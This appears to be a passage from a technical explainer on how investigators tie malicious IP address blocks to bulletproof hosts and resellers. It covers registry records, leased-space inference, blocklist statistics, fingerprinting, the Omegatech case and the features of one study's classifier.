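The 2023 proposal made it easier for members to comply by letting them create one entry, with the status AGGREGATED-BY-LIR, for many assignments that have the same purpose and contact details. The status already existed for IPv6, the newer addressing system, and RIPE NCC introduced it for IPv4 on 1 July 2024 (Dall'Ara, 2024, *2023-04 Policy Proposal Implemented*). In a sample entry from *2023-04 Proposal Accepted*, a cloud provider lists itself as the contact and uses one record instead of 256 to register 256 addresses for customers' virtual machines.

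The entry shows outsiders where the provider's rental pool begins and ends and what it is for, which is new information if the provider had previously registered nothing. But if it had registered each customer, outsiders can no longer see the boundaries between customers. They would be unable to distinguish a reseller who rents 40 of the 256 machines from the rest of the pool, and the owner test would attribute the whole block to the provider. Auditors can ask the provider how many assignments the entry covers, but the public record doesn't have to include that number.

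The proposal's presenters hoped it would improve coverage, but RIPE's *Update about AGGREGATED-BY-LIR IPv4* (2023) also mentions a concern that it might indirectly change the rules on contact details. The old policy said that a customer with its own network needed a separate entry with its own contact details, although a provider could give its own details instead if the customer was an individual. The current policy does not contain that sentence.

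The change is probably smaller in practice than it looks. RIPE NCC told its community that it accepts a member's own contact details for a customer if the two have agreed on this. In its analysis of the proposal, it also acknowledged that it cannot enforce which contact details members enter. A provider could therefore already leave out a reseller's name before 2024.

ARIN instead requires providers to register any reassigned block of eight or more addresses within seven days. The researchers' /29 from ColoCrossing, which has eight addresses, was exactly at this limit. A reseller who rents only four addresses may leave no record.

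Checks on existing entries are infrequent. An employee of one registry told Beverly and colleagues that the registry checks compliance with policy before it hands out addresses, but afterwards investigates only when someone complains. RIPE NCC does routinely check its members' registrations. It completed 221 checks in November 2025 and had 20,035 members (RIPE NCC, 2025). At that rate, it would check each member about once every seven and a half years.

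Alrwais and colleagues assumed that providers record their resellers correctly, and their early results suggested that many of the abused providers did. They also argued that a provider that stopped recording its resellers might be complicit. That inference looks unsafe because ten thousand RIPE NCC members have allocations with nothing recorded inside, and most of them are presumably just avoiding paperwork. A missing record also does not rule out a reseller. Only 24% of the servers sampled from the seized records of one large bulletproof host were in a visible sub-allocation.

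### Missing, old and false details

Researchers studying the whole internet need bulk copies of the registries' databases, because looking up millions of blocks one at a time would overload the lookup service. But some registries remove personal data from these copies, including details that the owner test depends on. When Alrwais and colleagues collected theirs, only ARIN and APNIC supplied everything. RIPE NCC left out the keys of organisations and people, LACNIC left out the owners of blocks, and AFRINIC removed the part of each email address before the @ sign. The team then looked up incomplete or recently changed records individually.

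Records also change quickly. In an average month, providers updated 11% of the objects in the RIPE Database and added another 8%. An investigator who looks up an address from a year-old phishing report may find a different tenant from the one who held it at the time. To account for these changes, Alrwais and colleagues saved a copy of the databases every day and analysed copies ten days apart.

The errors accumulate over longer periods. In *Back-to-the-Future Whois*, Streibelt, Lindorfer and colleagues (2022) compared present-day attributions of addresses with attributions based on archived routing data. The two disagreed for 7.67% of the prefixes in data from 2015, but for only 0.49% in data from October 2022. Much of the effect on one study of universities' cloud use arose because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had sold a large part of its address space to Amazon, so university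 services that had been on MIT's network in 2015 appeared to be on Amazon's. About 75% of American universities seemed to use Amazon at the start of the period when the study used present-day data, compared with about 60% when it used data from the correct dates.

An up-to-date record can still be false, like ColoCrossing's entry for the researchers' invented reseller. Beverly and colleagues found that the registered region or country matched the measured location for more than 98% of the prefixes they examined. This suggests that registered locations are usually accurate, but a bulletproof host with an invented name would also pass this check if its server was in the registered country.

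### Finding leased blocks

Leased addresses come without an internet connection, so the customer has to find a network to announce them. In early 2025, *From Scarcity to Opportunity*, by Degen, Du and colleagues, found a median asking price of $0.53 per address per month at one large broker, or about $136 for a /24. Buying an address cost about $34. Leases could be as short as a month, and the customer's name did not have to appear in WHOIS.

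Du and colleagues found leased address blocks by comparing registration records with routing data. A customer normally gets its connection from the company that gave it the addresses, so if an unrelated network announces the block, the customer has probably leased it.

They began with the tree of registered blocks from April 2024, leaving out blocks smaller than a /24 and legacy space, which organisations received before the regional registries existed. For each leaf, they looked up which AS announced it and which AS announced the larger block at the top of the tree. They then listed the ASes registered to the larger block's holder and checked whether the leaf's AS had any known business relationship with those ASes. The table gives the results for RIPE NCC's region.

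| Who announces the leaf? | Conclusion | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody announces it or the larger block | Unused | 63,670 |
| Nobody separately, but someone announces the larger block | Ordinary customer of the holder | 204,337 |
| An AS related to the holder | Customer with its own route | 59,094 |
| An AS unrelated to the holder | Leased | 28,646 |

Of GCI's two smaller blocks, the /23 counts as an ordinary customer's block because nobody announced it separately and GCI's AS8851 announced the /18 that contains it. Google's AS15169, which had no known relationship with GCI, announced the other block, a /24. The maintainer of the /24 was IPXO, a large leasing broker. Someone probably leased the block through IPXO and took it to Google's cloud, but neither the registration nor the route identifies that customer.

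Du and colleagues counted 47,318 leased prefixes across all five registries. These made up 4.1% of all announced prefixes but only 0.9% of the announced address space, because leased blocks tend to be small. Stark Industries was among the five networks that announced the most leased prefixes in both the RIPE NCC and ARIN regions.

The method would not find the ColoCrossing reseller because its /29 is too small. Even with a /24, the reseller would look like an ordinary customer because ColoCrossing also supplied the connection. The method is better suited to an operation with leased prefixes, such as Virtualine.

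### How reliable the lease inference is

The test set contained 9,478 prefixes that registered brokers had leased out and 5,378 that five large internet providers used for their own customers. The method correctly identified 7,735 of the leases and wrongly flagged 121 of the providers' prefixes, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 82%. Nearly all of the missed leases were blocks that nobody was announcing at the time, so they could not have hosted anything. Of the 121 wrongly flagged prefixes, 110 involved Vodafone, whose many subsidiaries looked like unrelated companies.

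The 98% precision is probably too optimistic for the whole internet. Leases made up 64% of the test set, but the method classified only 29% of all leaf blocks with their own route as leased. If its error rates stayed the same, precision across those blocks would be between 94% and 95%. The five providers may also have been easy cases. The method ranked PSINet, a defunct provider that Cogent had acquired, as the second-largest lessor in ARIN's region, with 1,233 leased prefixes. Most of those were errors, because the company ownership data did not include the acquisition.

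Degen and colleagues also tested the method on 366 prefixes that had disappeared from two brokers' marketplaces. It classified 129 of them, or 35%, as leased. This is a weak test of recall because the brokers did not reveal whether customers had rented the other 237, and some customers may not have announced their blocks yet.

### Is leased space more abusive?

Du and colleagues checked their leased prefixes against a Spamhaus list of ASes that criminals use. Listed ASes announced 1.1% of the leased prefixes and 0.2% of the others, so a leased prefix was about five times as likely to be announced by a listed AS.

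Degen and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from January and February 2025, in which they classified 6.1% of announced prefixes as leased. This time they checked the addresses against a cautious combination of eight blocklists and counted a prefix as listed if it overlapped with any entry. They compared each leased prefix with a randomly chosen non-leased prefix of the same size, and repeated the sampling ten times. On an average day, 0.518% of the leased prefixes and 0.179% of the non-leased ones were listed, a ratio of 2.89.

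The ratios of five and 2.89 probably differ mainly because the studies measured different things. If a criminal network announces 20 leased prefixes and uses only one for malware, the Spamhaus comparison counts all 20, while the 2025 comparison may count only one. But the 2025 comparison also counts a leased prefix with a single hacked server on an honest network. Matching the prefixes by size may also have changed the ratio, as may the ten months between the studies.

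The result depends on the choice of blocklist. When Degen and colleagues used a much broader collection of lists, 32.0% of leased prefixes and 17.4% of the others were listed, and the ratio fell to 1.84. The ratio also varied with the reason for listing. Leased prefixes were 2.59 times as likely as the others to be listed for anonymity services such as open proxies, which are not necessarily abusive, but less likely to be listed for spam.

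The 2.89 estimate is better for judging what happens on the addresses themselves, while the Spamhaus figure better reflects how often leased space ends up on networks that criminals use. Both studies used the same method to find leases, so they share its mistakes. Some of the difference may also come from heavier use, because a company that pays monthly for addresses is less likely to leave them idle.

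A lease is a reason to look more closely at a block that has already attracted complaints, but none of these ratios would justify blocking leased space in general. On the cautious list, about 99.5% of leased prefixes were clean on any given day.

Degen and colleagues also looked for signs that abusers moved from lease to lease. Half of the prefixes that were blocklisted during a lease were listed within 27 days of its start, although the start dates could be wrong by up to 16 days. The share of blocklisted prefixes was still rising five months after leases began, which suggests that abusers did not routinely swap their blocks every month. A block's past listings had no measurable effect on its asking price, so operators did not have to pay extra for a clean one.

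### Route authorisations as evidence

A lease may leave another public trace in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of digital certificates for routing. The holder of a block can publish a route origin authorisation, a signed statement specifying which AS may announce the block. Many networks reject announcements that conflict with these statements.

The lessor normally keeps control of the authorisation. Li, Wan and Chung (2026) explain in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* that most lessors avoid formally reassigning a block in the registry, because the customer could then refuse to return it. When a broker is involved, the lessor typically puts the broker's details in the registration record. An investigator who looks up the block will then find the broker or the holder, but not the customer.

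If the lessor forgets to update the authorisation, the customer's legitimate announcement looks like a hijacking. Li and colleagues studied 42,654 prefixes whose announcements had conflicted with an authorisation at some point over 18 months. Earlier methods could explain all but 7,209 of them as configuration errors. Leasing accounted for about 36% of the remainder, and a mixture of leasing and other arrangements for another 6%. They also found that 73.4% of the alerts from hijack-detection systems such as Cloudflare Radar were false alarms. An unexpected AS announcing a leased block is therefore poor evidence of crime.

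A valid authorisation does not show that a block's user is honest either. Du and colleagues found that 1.6% of authorisations for leased prefixes named an AS on the Spamhaus list, compared with 0.2% for other prefixes. RPKI can now prevent spammers from hijacking unused address space, as they once did, but they can lease a block and get a valid authorisation for it.

Authorisations can help reconstruct a block's history. Li and colleagues examined AS49870's conflicting July 2023 announcement of 45.67.13.0/24 and found that the authorisation still named a previous lessee's network. Du and colleagues followed another IPXO block for two years and saw its authorisation change from one AS to the next. Between leases, IPXO authorised "AS0", meaning nobody may announce the block. An investigator can use these changes to estimate when one lease ended and another began, even if the WHOIS record stayed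 the same.

This kind of evidence is likely to become more common. Li, Xu and Chung report in *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* that the number of leased prefixes grew from about 35,000 to 45,000 in four years, and that these are more likely than other prefixes to have authorisations. Lessors still control the authorisations for about three-quarters of leased prefixes, so they can make an abusive customer's block unreachable from many networks. But an authorisation identifies only the AS that announces a block. For GCI's /24 that AS is Google's, and Google could be announcing the block for any of its cloud customers.

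## How are malicious addresses grouped to find a bad block and its operator?

Registration records can show where a tenant's block begins and ends, but not how the tenant behaves. To judge that, investigators take lists of malicious addresses and look for blocks with too many of them.

### Do malicious addresses cluster?

In *Using uncleanliness to predict future botnet addresses* (2007), Collins, Shimeall and colleagues tested whether hacked machines cluster more than ordinary ones do. They reasoned that automated attacks eventually reach every public address, so a machine's chance of infection depends mostly on how well its administrators maintain the network. They called badly run networks "unclean".

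The team started with 621,861 addresses of bots (infected computers in a botnet) from October 2006 and counted how many blocks of a given size they occupied. Fewer blocks meant tighter clustering. For comparison, the team drew 1,000 random samples from 47 million addresses that had exchanged data with a large network they monitored. Randomly generated addresses would have been a poor comparison because much of the address space is empty, so even ordinary computers would have looked clustered. The bots occupied fewer blocks than the random samples, as did the addresses that sent spam, scanned for weaknesses or hosted phishing pages.

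The clusters also lasted. Collins and colleagues took 186 addresses from a small botnet seen in May 2006 and checked the surrounding blocks five months later. These blocks predicted the locations of new bots, spammers and scanners better than blocks around random addresses did. They did not predict phishing sites, but an older list of phishing addresses did. The researchers suggested that phishers prefer proper web servers in data centres, whereas a bot can be a home computer behind a firewall. Reports of infected home computers are therefore little help in finding a bulletproof host, and lists of phishing pages and botnet control servers are more useful.

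The team also worked out what would have happened if the monitored network had blocked all 173 /24 blocks containing the 186 addresses. In two weeks, 1,030 addresses in those blocks contacted the network. Of these, 287 were listed as hostile in other reports, 35 appeared innocent, and 708 never exchanged any data but behaved suspiciously. Excluding the 708, 89% of the rest were hostile. The percentage was high partly because few of the network's legitimate visitors came from the same blocks as the botnet, which had 70% of its addresses in Turkey.

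### Choosing the block

Block size greatly affects how many innocent and hostile addresses are included. When Collins and colleagues repeated the calculation with /26 blocks, which hold 64 addresses each, only one innocent address remained, but the number of hostile addresses fell from 287 to 81.

Grouping malicious addresses into blocks of equal size makes counts easy to compare, and using fixed /24s requires no registration records. But /24 boundaries are arbitrary, so one block may contain 32 tenants with eight addresses each, while a larger tenant may occupy several blocks.

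A routed prefix is a real administrative unit, but it is often far too big to isolate a bad block. *Catching Malware En Masse* (Mahjoub, Reuille and Toonk, 2014) described 86 small ranges that suspicious customers had reserved at the hosting company OVH over four months. The researchers worked for OpenDNS, which ran a DNS service and could see which domains pointed to these ranges. The customers used 360 of the 608 addresses in the ranges (59%) for malicious sites and their name servers. All 86 ranges lay inside four routed prefixes with 73,728 addresses in total, so the malicious addresses made up only 0.5% of those prefixes.

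A registered block most closely matches the addresses a tenant actually holds. Alrwais and colleagues found that sub-allocations in RIPE NCC's region averaged about 130 addresses, roughly half a /24. But grouping by registered block works only if the provider has recorded the tenant. They also found that providers sometimes put several resellers in one registered block, so a bad reseller can damage an honest one's reputation.

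### How many bad addresses are too many?

Some blocks will contain several bad addresses by chance. Suppose that 0.2% of all addresses are on a blocklist and that each address has the same independent chance of being there. A /24 should then contain 256 × 0.002, or about 0.5, listed addresses. The chance of finding exactly j of them is

P(j) = C(256, j) × 0.002^j × 0.998^(256−j)

where C(256, j) is the number of ways to choose j addresses out of 256. This gives a 59.9% chance of none, 30.7% of one and 7.9% of two, which leaves about 1.5% for three or more.

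A harmless /24 has a 1.5% chance of triggering an alarm set at three bad addresses, so checking many blocks can produce many false alarms. Alrwais and colleagues scanned about 192,000 registered blocks at a time. If all of them were harmless /24s, about 2,900 would trigger the alarm by chance.

| Bad addresses needed for an alarm | Chance for one harmless /24 | False alarms in 192,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
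| 3 | 1.5% | 2,900 |
| 5 | 0.019% | 36 |
| 7 | 0.00011% | 0.2 |
| 12 | Less than one in a trillion | Practically none |

The threshold for malicious addresses has to change with the size of the block. A harmless /29 has about a 0.011% chance of containing two or more, so two in a /29 are stronger evidence than five in a /24. The test is weak if a reseller uses only one of the eight addresses in a /29 for abuse at any time, because about 1.6% of harmless /29s are expected to contain a single malicious address.

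### When one cause produces several bad addresses

These probabilities are much too optimistic because bad addresses are not independent. One customer may run a dozen servers with the same unpatched software, and an attacker who can break into one can break into all of them. A single hacked server may also have several addresses.

Suppose the background rate is still 0.2%, but hacked addresses come in batches of four within the same /24. The average block then has 0.128 batches, and 12% of blocks have at least one. An alarm set at three addresses would go off for about 23,000 of the 192,000 harmless blocks. Even the threshold of twelve, which needs three batches, would produce about 60 false alarms.

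Shared hosting also makes abuse hard to count, because a company may put hundreds of customers' websites on one server with one address. If an attacker takes over the server and adds a phishing page to every site, an investigator will find one bad address but hundreds of bad domains. Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, counted distinct pairs of domain and address, because counting addresses alone badly underestimates abuse on shared servers. With this method, however, the single break-in would count as hundreds of incidents.

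Abuse counts vary far more than they would if incidents were independent. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) measured this for phishing at 45,358 hosting providers using dispersion, which compares the scatter of the counts around a model's predictions with the scatter that independent events would produce. A value of 1 means that the two match. The dispersion was 2,935 when the model predicted the same count for every provider, and 13 when it accounted for providers' size and type of business.

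The remaining 13 could come from batches of hacked sites or from differences between providers that the model left out, but the figure doesn't show which. It also describes whole companies, not /24s. Still, it is a good reason to treat the simple test as a way to choose blocks for closer inspection. An investigator can also set the threshold from the counts in real blocks of the same size and kind instead of from the formula.

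### Allowing for size and customers

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference in abuse between providers reflected their security efforts. They matched 131,018 phishing domains from 2015 with their hosting providers. They identified the providers from WHOIS instead of routing data, because earlier research had found that a hosting provider shares its AS with seven others on average.

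The model predicted each provider's number of phishing domains from four facts:

- how many addresses the provider held
- how many of those addresses hosted websites
- how many domains it hosted
- what share of the domains were on addresses with more than ten domains

The first fact alone explained 22% of the variation in phishing counts, and all four together explained 84%. None of them directly measures how hard a provider works to prevent abuse.

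Dividing abuse counts by address space, as BGP Ranking does for whole networks, is a crude correction for size. When the model included only the number of addresses, a provider ten times as large had about 3.3 times as much phishing, not ten times as much, so dividing by size makes large providers look too clean. One reason phishing doesn't grow in proportion to address space is that broadband companies hold many addresses for home customers and host few websites.

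The team also matched 105 pairs of similar providers and collected details about them that would have taken too long to gather for every provider. Phishing was more common at providers that hosted popular websites or many WordPress sites, and less common at more expensive ones. These and other added factors explained 77% of the remaining variation.

A provider's own choices matter, even though the model counts one of them, whether to sell cheap shared hosting, as structure. Most phishing sites in the data were probably on hacked accounts, so the model mainly describes where the victims of hacking are. It can still help find a reseller by predicting how many phishing domains to expect at a provider. If the model predicts 40 and the provider has 300, an investigator has a reason to look for a bad tenant.

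The count of malicious addresses depends heavily on who compiled the data. To answer a question from the Dutch police about which hosting providers in the Netherlands were worst, Noroozian and colleagues combined eight feeds from 2014, covering malware, phishing, botnet servers, child abuse material and police takedown requests. Of the domain and address pairs, 93% appeared in only one feed. A provider could therefore rank badly in one feed and well in another without changing its behaviour.

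They also found a drawback in every measure of size they considered:

| Measure of size | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Addresses announced | Favours networks with many addresses that host nothing |
| Addresses that host websites | Counts a server with a thousand sites the same as a server with one |
| Domains hosted | Understates companies whose customers all use subdomains of one domain |

Noroozian and colleagues separated the number of incidents from how long each one lasted. Any large provider will have incidents, but it can choose how quickly to respond, so persistence is better evidence against a reseller than a high count. The team assigned abuse to whole ASes, though, so even a long-lasting problem in a reseller's block counted against the upstream provider.

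### Server fingerprints

Once investigators have found a bad block, they can look for others with the same operator. Operators who rent many servers usually set them up from a prepared disk image, so every copy has the same software. A scanner can record a server's fingerprint, which is the combination of ports that accept connections and program versions that respond.

Mahjoub and colleagues used fingerprints to follow a group that hosted the Nuclear exploit kit, software that attacks visitors' browsers. The group reserved small address ranges from OVH's Canadian business, and ARIN's records listed these ranges with customer numbers. On 7 February 2014, the group moved to a Ukrainian host, where RIPE NCC's records did not show who had reserved which ranges. But thirteen consecutive addresses there had identical software, so the researchers flagged the range as likely to host the next attacks.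 A week later the group moved to a Russian host, and eight days after that it returned to OVH.

The researchers reported that fingerprints and customer records together predicted the next attack addresses with "practically no false positives", but they gave no count of correct and wrong predictions. The fingerprints alone would have been weak evidence. The Ukrainian servers and some of those at OVH ran the same versions of a remote-login program and a web server, but these were the standard versions in Debian 6, a popular free operating system, so many legitimate servers ran them too. The Russian servers ran the versions from Debian 7, so the fingerprint changed when the group moved. The better clue was that every live address in a small, newly rented range had the same setup. The group had also left its name servers at OVH, which gave the researchers another way to follow it.

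The group at first brought addresses online in bulk and in numerical order, but it soon adapted and began activating them at random, one or a few at a time, just before an attack. It also began to use OVH's European address space, where public records contained less information about customers.

Cryptographic keys are more distinctive than software versions. Each server should generate its own key for remote logins, but an operator who copies a disk image without replacing the key gives every copy the same one. Two unrelated operators would never generate the same key by chance, but they could share one if both used a provider's image that already contained a key. Investigators therefore first have to check how widely a key occurs. Web servers also present certificates that list the domain names they cover. A certificate that lists domains hosted in two blocks is good evidence that the same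 person controls both sets of domains, though a company that manages websites for many clients may also put their domains on one certificate.

Outages that happen at the same times can link blocks that have their own routes. Mahjoub and colleagues compared two small networks that had hosted similar malware and found that both had gone offline 18 times between July and September 2013, at nearly the same minute each time. Their common carrier had only one outage in that period, so it could not have caused the other 17. The two networks almost certainly depended on the same equipment. They may also have had the same operator, but two customers in one unreliable data centre would show the same pattern. The method does not work for a reseller's /29, which has no route of its own.

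### Following domains that move together

A bulletproof host has to keep its customers online when it leaves a block. In three of the purchases Alrwais and colleagues made from bulletproof hosts, the host moved them to another block after their addresses were blocklisted. A customer's domain name usually stays the same during such a move, so passive DNS shows it moving from one block to another.

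The researchers turned these moves into a graph in which each point was a registered block. They linked two blocks if more than half of the domains on one had moved to the other. They then grouped all blocks that were linked, directly or through other blocks.

Suppose block A hosts 200 domains and 120 of them (60%) later appear on block B, so the program draws an edge between A and B. If 70 of B's 120 domains then move to block C, it draws another between B and C. A, B and C now form one group, even if few domains were on all three.

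The team found 592 groups. The largest spanned 35 blocks in three ASes and contained 841 domains, most of them for botnet control. It was active from January 2011 to May 2016. Examining any single block would not have revealed the operation's size or age. Of the five large groups the researchers detailed, two stayed within one AS, so their domains moved between blocks of the same network.

The 50% threshold excludes many coincidental moves, but a careful operator can stay below it. If the host in the example split A's 200 domains evenly between four new blocks, each would receive 25% and the program would draw no edges. An honest provider that moves all its customers to new addresses also creates the same edge as a bulletproof host.

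A group may also represent a customer instead of a host. In two groups, the domains followed a single naming pattern, such as 713811.xyz and 939211.xyz. Alrwais and colleagues thought each group probably represented one private customer, because a host with many customers should have more varied domain names. The graph covered only blocks that their classifier had flagged, so it could not show a move to a block the classifier had missed.

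### How Spamhaus lists whole ranges

Human investigators at Spamhaus decide which address ranges are bad enough to block completely. Spamhaus' main blocklist, the SBL, contains 30,000 to 40,000 listings of single addresses and ranges. The Don't Route Or Peer list (DROP) is a small subset that firewalls and internet carriers can use to discard all traffic to and from the listed ranges. According to Spamhaus' *Don't Route Or Peer Lists (DROP)*, investigators add a range only after gathering evidence that a cybercrime group or bulletproof host controls it. Typical evidence is that the host ignores abuse reports or moves abusive customers to new addresses.

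DROP originally covered only blocks that criminals had received directly from a registry. Spamhaus put sub-allocated blocks on a separate list, EDROP, so that cautious carriers could use DROP alone. It merged the two lists on 10 April 2024 (Spamhaus, 2024). The registries had run out of IPv4 addresses, and most organisations were getting theirs from brokers, usually on temporary leases, so the distinction between direct and sub-allocated blocks was no longer useful. Spamhaus now considers only who uses a range.

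Under the merged policy, DROP can now include a reseller's block even if its upstream provider is legitimate. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* still contains the old rule that DROP excludes space a legitimate network has reassigned, even to confirmed spammers. Spamhaus promises never to list space that a legitimate network controls, and it re-evaluates the listings every day because tenants change so often.

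In the wider SBL, Spamhaus may extend a listing from the offending addresses to a larger range, the provider's own infrastructure or even its whole network. It may do so, for example, when a provider ignores listings for a long time or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back. In an October presentation, Spamhaus (2024) described such escalations as rare and a last resort, and included dishonesty about a problem among the triggers. An address can therefore be on the SBL because of its provider's behavior, even if its user did nothing wrong. Researchers who count every SBL address as malicious would misclassify these addresses.

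### Omegatech: the hosting outlasts the domains

Omegatech shows why investigators track blocks as well as domains. In October 2026, American prosecutors attributed that trading name, among others, to Virtualine. Omegatech's network, AS202412, appeared in the registry in January 2026. *Disposable Domains, Durable Hosting* (Johnson, 2026) describes five months of attacks from that network on customers of the security company Black Hills Information Security.

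The attacks that succeeded began with a fake page that asked visitors to prove they were human by pasting a command into Windows. This page always came from Omegatech, from at least seven addresses in six /24s. Later steps varied, with one group of attackers storing its malware at Omegatech and another on Amazon's storage service. Some used ordinary domains to control infected machines, while others read the control server's address from a blockchain.

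The attackers replaced domains quickly. Johnson saw twelve on one address, 178.16.52.101, including authorization-code.info and enter-code-cdn.info. A shared certificate revealed another domain from the batch before any customer had visited it, which shows that the attackers had a replacement ready. Blocking the address would have stopped all twelve domains, without leaving defenders permanently behind as they blocked each new one.

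The hosting looks constant partly because Johnson chose attacks that ran through Omegatech, so the study could easily have missed the same attackers' use of other hosts. Independent data still supports the main point. ConnectWise's *OmegaTech* reviewed incidents from the first half of 2026 at a company that sells software to IT service firms. Omegatech's addresses appeared every month, and 17 of the 24 addresses observed appeared more than once. The busiest /24 block, which was involved in nearly 45% of the Omegatech incidents, contained Johnson's 178.16.52.101.

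ConnectWise's figures also show how misleading a count of addresses can be. The 24 Omegatech addresses were only 0.55% of all addresses linked to incidents, yet they appeared in 14.25% of the incidents. Omegatech announced 5,120 addresses at the time, so only about 0.47% of its space was visibly involved. That share has to be compared with a background rate from the same data. Against the invented 0.2% rate used earlier, it would look unremarkable. ConnectWise's data had only about 4,400 incident-linked addresses, out of roughly three billion announced on the internet. If they had been spread evenly, the expected number at Omegatech would have been less than 0.01, rather than 24.

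Other networks had previously announced all 20 of the company's prefixes that ConnectWise examined. Twelve had passed through the AS that someone had registered in the name of metaspinner net, and these were quite possibly the same twelve that Lanedo took over in October 2025. ConnectWise did not treat this as proof of common ownership, because address blocks often change hands for ordinary reasons. The prosecutors' later list of trading names includes both Lanedo and Omegatech, which makes the connection much more convincing.

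The analysts also found that their own records still labelled about 400 suspicious addresses in Omegatech's current space with the networks that had announced them earlier, so a search for AS202412 missed them. A blocklist of prefixes also goes out of date, since Omegatech had grown from 20 to 24 /24s by September. ConnectWise recommended that companies with no business need for the network block whatever prefixes it currently announces. Johnson went further and advised blocking the whole AS, having found nothing legitimate that customers needed from it. By 28 August, two months before the police seized Virtualine's website, the Czech research network CESNET was showing an Omegatech address as listed on DROP.

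## How does a classifier for sub-allocated blocks work?

Spamhaus's investigators judge address ranges one at a time, so no person ever examines most of the millions of registered blocks. Alrwais and colleagues built a classifier that sorts sub-allocated blocks into malicious and clean ones on a much larger scale. When they published it in 2017, they believed it was the first such system described in detail.

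### What goes in

The system starts with 25 copies of the registries' WHOIS records, taken ten days apart from 25 December 2015 to 21 August 2016. Each copy contained about nine million block records, and the tree of address ranges showed which of them were sub-allocations.

To find out what was on the blocks, the team sent 82,000 queries to a passive DNS database and got back between 1.5 and 1.8 terabytes of records, including the number of look-ups for each host name. These counts understate the traffic to popular sites, because DNS servers cache recent answers and the sensors recorded only the look-ups that a server could not answer from its cache.

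The third input was the reputation of the surrounding autonomous system (AS). The researchers averaged each AS's BGP Ranking scores over 2015 and 2016.

The researchers based the classifier on habits that a bulletproof host would find hard to give up, most of which leave traces in DNS. They used blocklists to label examples and check results, but the classifier does not count the listed addresses inside a block, because a block of eight addresses rarely produces enough reports for the count to mean much. The classifier can therefore flag a block that has no blocklisted addresses, but the evidence against such a block is circumstantial.

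### Which blocks get a score

Before scoring anything, the program drops every block that fails any of three tests:

- The block must be a leaf, with no smaller registered block inside it.
- More than ten host names must have pointed to it.
- More than 25% of its addresses must have appeared in passive DNS.

The last two tests are meant to select blocks used for hosting. Both minimum thresholds are averages from a set of top hosting companies, so the tests exclude some real hosting blocks that fall below those averages.

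The second test counts host names rather than registered domains, which can change whether a block passes. One block of 16 addresses under ColoCrossing had 13 host names, including mail226.viralmoneyraising.net and mail227.viralmoneyraising.net. All 13 belonged to one registered domain, which was part of a spam campaign that lasted more than 19 months. The block passed the test and the classifier flagged it. It would have failed if the test had counted registered domains, because it had only one.

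Of roughly 8.3 million sub-allocations a day, about 192,000 (2.3%) passed all three tests, although the paper's regional figures add up to about 214,000. So most blocks that the classifier has not flagged are blocks it never scored.

Many of the excluded blocks are office networks or empty space, but a bulletproof reseller's block can also fail the tests. Malware that contacts its control server by IP address needs no host name, so a block full of such servers could look unused. To pass, a /24 needs at least 65 addresses in DNS, while a /29 needs three. If a reseller registers separate blocks for its customers, the program drops the reseller's block and scores only the customer blocks that pass on their own.

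### What the 14 features measure

The program calculates 14 features for each remaining block: two from WHOIS, one from BGP Ranking and eleven from passive DNS. Alrwais and colleagues chose them partly based on how much each would cost an operator to change.

The classifier's features include a block's size and age. The paper does not explain why size alone should separate good blocks from bad, but size gives context for the other features. Age matters because an operator tends to abandon a block once it has a bad reputation. In one set of labelled examples, malicious blocks averaged about 1,000 days old and clean ones about 3,000. That gap is large, though an average of nearly three years is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of bulletproof hosts leaving after a few months. An operator can easily change block size, but age is harder to fake. The operator would have to stay in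 one place while complaints and blocklistings accumulate, or find a provider willing to hand over a block without updating its old record. Age also counts against honest newcomers, whose blocks are young too.

**AS reputation.** Abuse by a reseller slightly worsens the score of the whole network, and providers with one bad tenant may well have others. A reseller can only improve its score by moving to a cleaner provider, which may cost more or evict abusers sooner. All tenants of a provider get the same score, so this feature can't distinguish between them.

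**Host names.** Four features measure look-ups per day, host names per day, how many names come and go, and how long they last. Customers of a bulletproof host replace their domains as defenders block them, so names should change quickly. On the blocks that the classifier later flagged, 87.7% of the 260 million host names had an average life of one day.

An operator could lower this turnover by turning away phishers and botnet owners, but they pay the most. Keeping each domain longer would also lower it, but would leave the domain exposed to blocklists. Adding thousands of harmless host names and leaving them in place would be cheaper, and would raise the average age of the names on the block. It would not hide the daily turnover, because the program does not divide turnover by the total number of names.

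Four more features measure how many addresses are in use each day, how many start or stop being used, how long each stays up without a break, and how long each has been in use overall. A host that rotates its customers through a block to escape blocklists produces many short stretches of use. If it stopped rotating them, customers would remain on blocklisted addresses.

The last three features measure how much of the block an operator uses and how many days the block has shown any DNS activity since it was registered. A reseller who pays for addresses wants to fill them with customers. About 60% of the blocks on a current Spamhaus list of spam operations had every address in use.

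The researchers argued that evading this last group would raise an operator's costs, but the increase looks small. Degen and colleagues found a median asking price of $0.53 per address per month in early 2025. At that price, leaving half of a /24 idle would cost about $68 a month. By comparison, a single customer with a botnet server paid about $250 in 2016.

### One block, feature by feature

Suppose Northpier, the invented reseller, sells bulletproof hosting from its eight addresses, and an honest web designer rents another eight from the same provider. The table compares the two. The paper gives each feature's name and what the program divides it by, but not the full formulas, so the calculations are a plausible interpretation.

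| Feature | Northpier | Web designer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block size | 8 | 8 |
| 2. Block age in days | 200 | 500 |
| 3. AS reputation | 1.0033 | 1.0033 |
| 4. DNS look-ups per day | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 5. Days with DNS activity ÷ block age | 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95 | 350 ÷ 500 = 0.70 |
| 6. Host names that arrive or leave per day | 60 | 0.8 |
| 7. Host names per day | 150 | 50 |
| 8. Average host-name age ÷ days with DNS activity | 5 ÷ 190 = 0.03 | 125 ÷ 350 = 0.36 |
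| 9. Addresses that start or stop per day ÷ block size | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 | 0.03 ÷ 8 = 0.004 |
| 10. Addresses in use per day ÷ block size | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 |
| 11. Average unbroken uptime ÷ block age | 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03 | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.30 |
| 12. Average days of use per address ÷ block age | 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75 | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.40 |
| 13–14. Addresses ever used ÷ block size (two versions) | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 |

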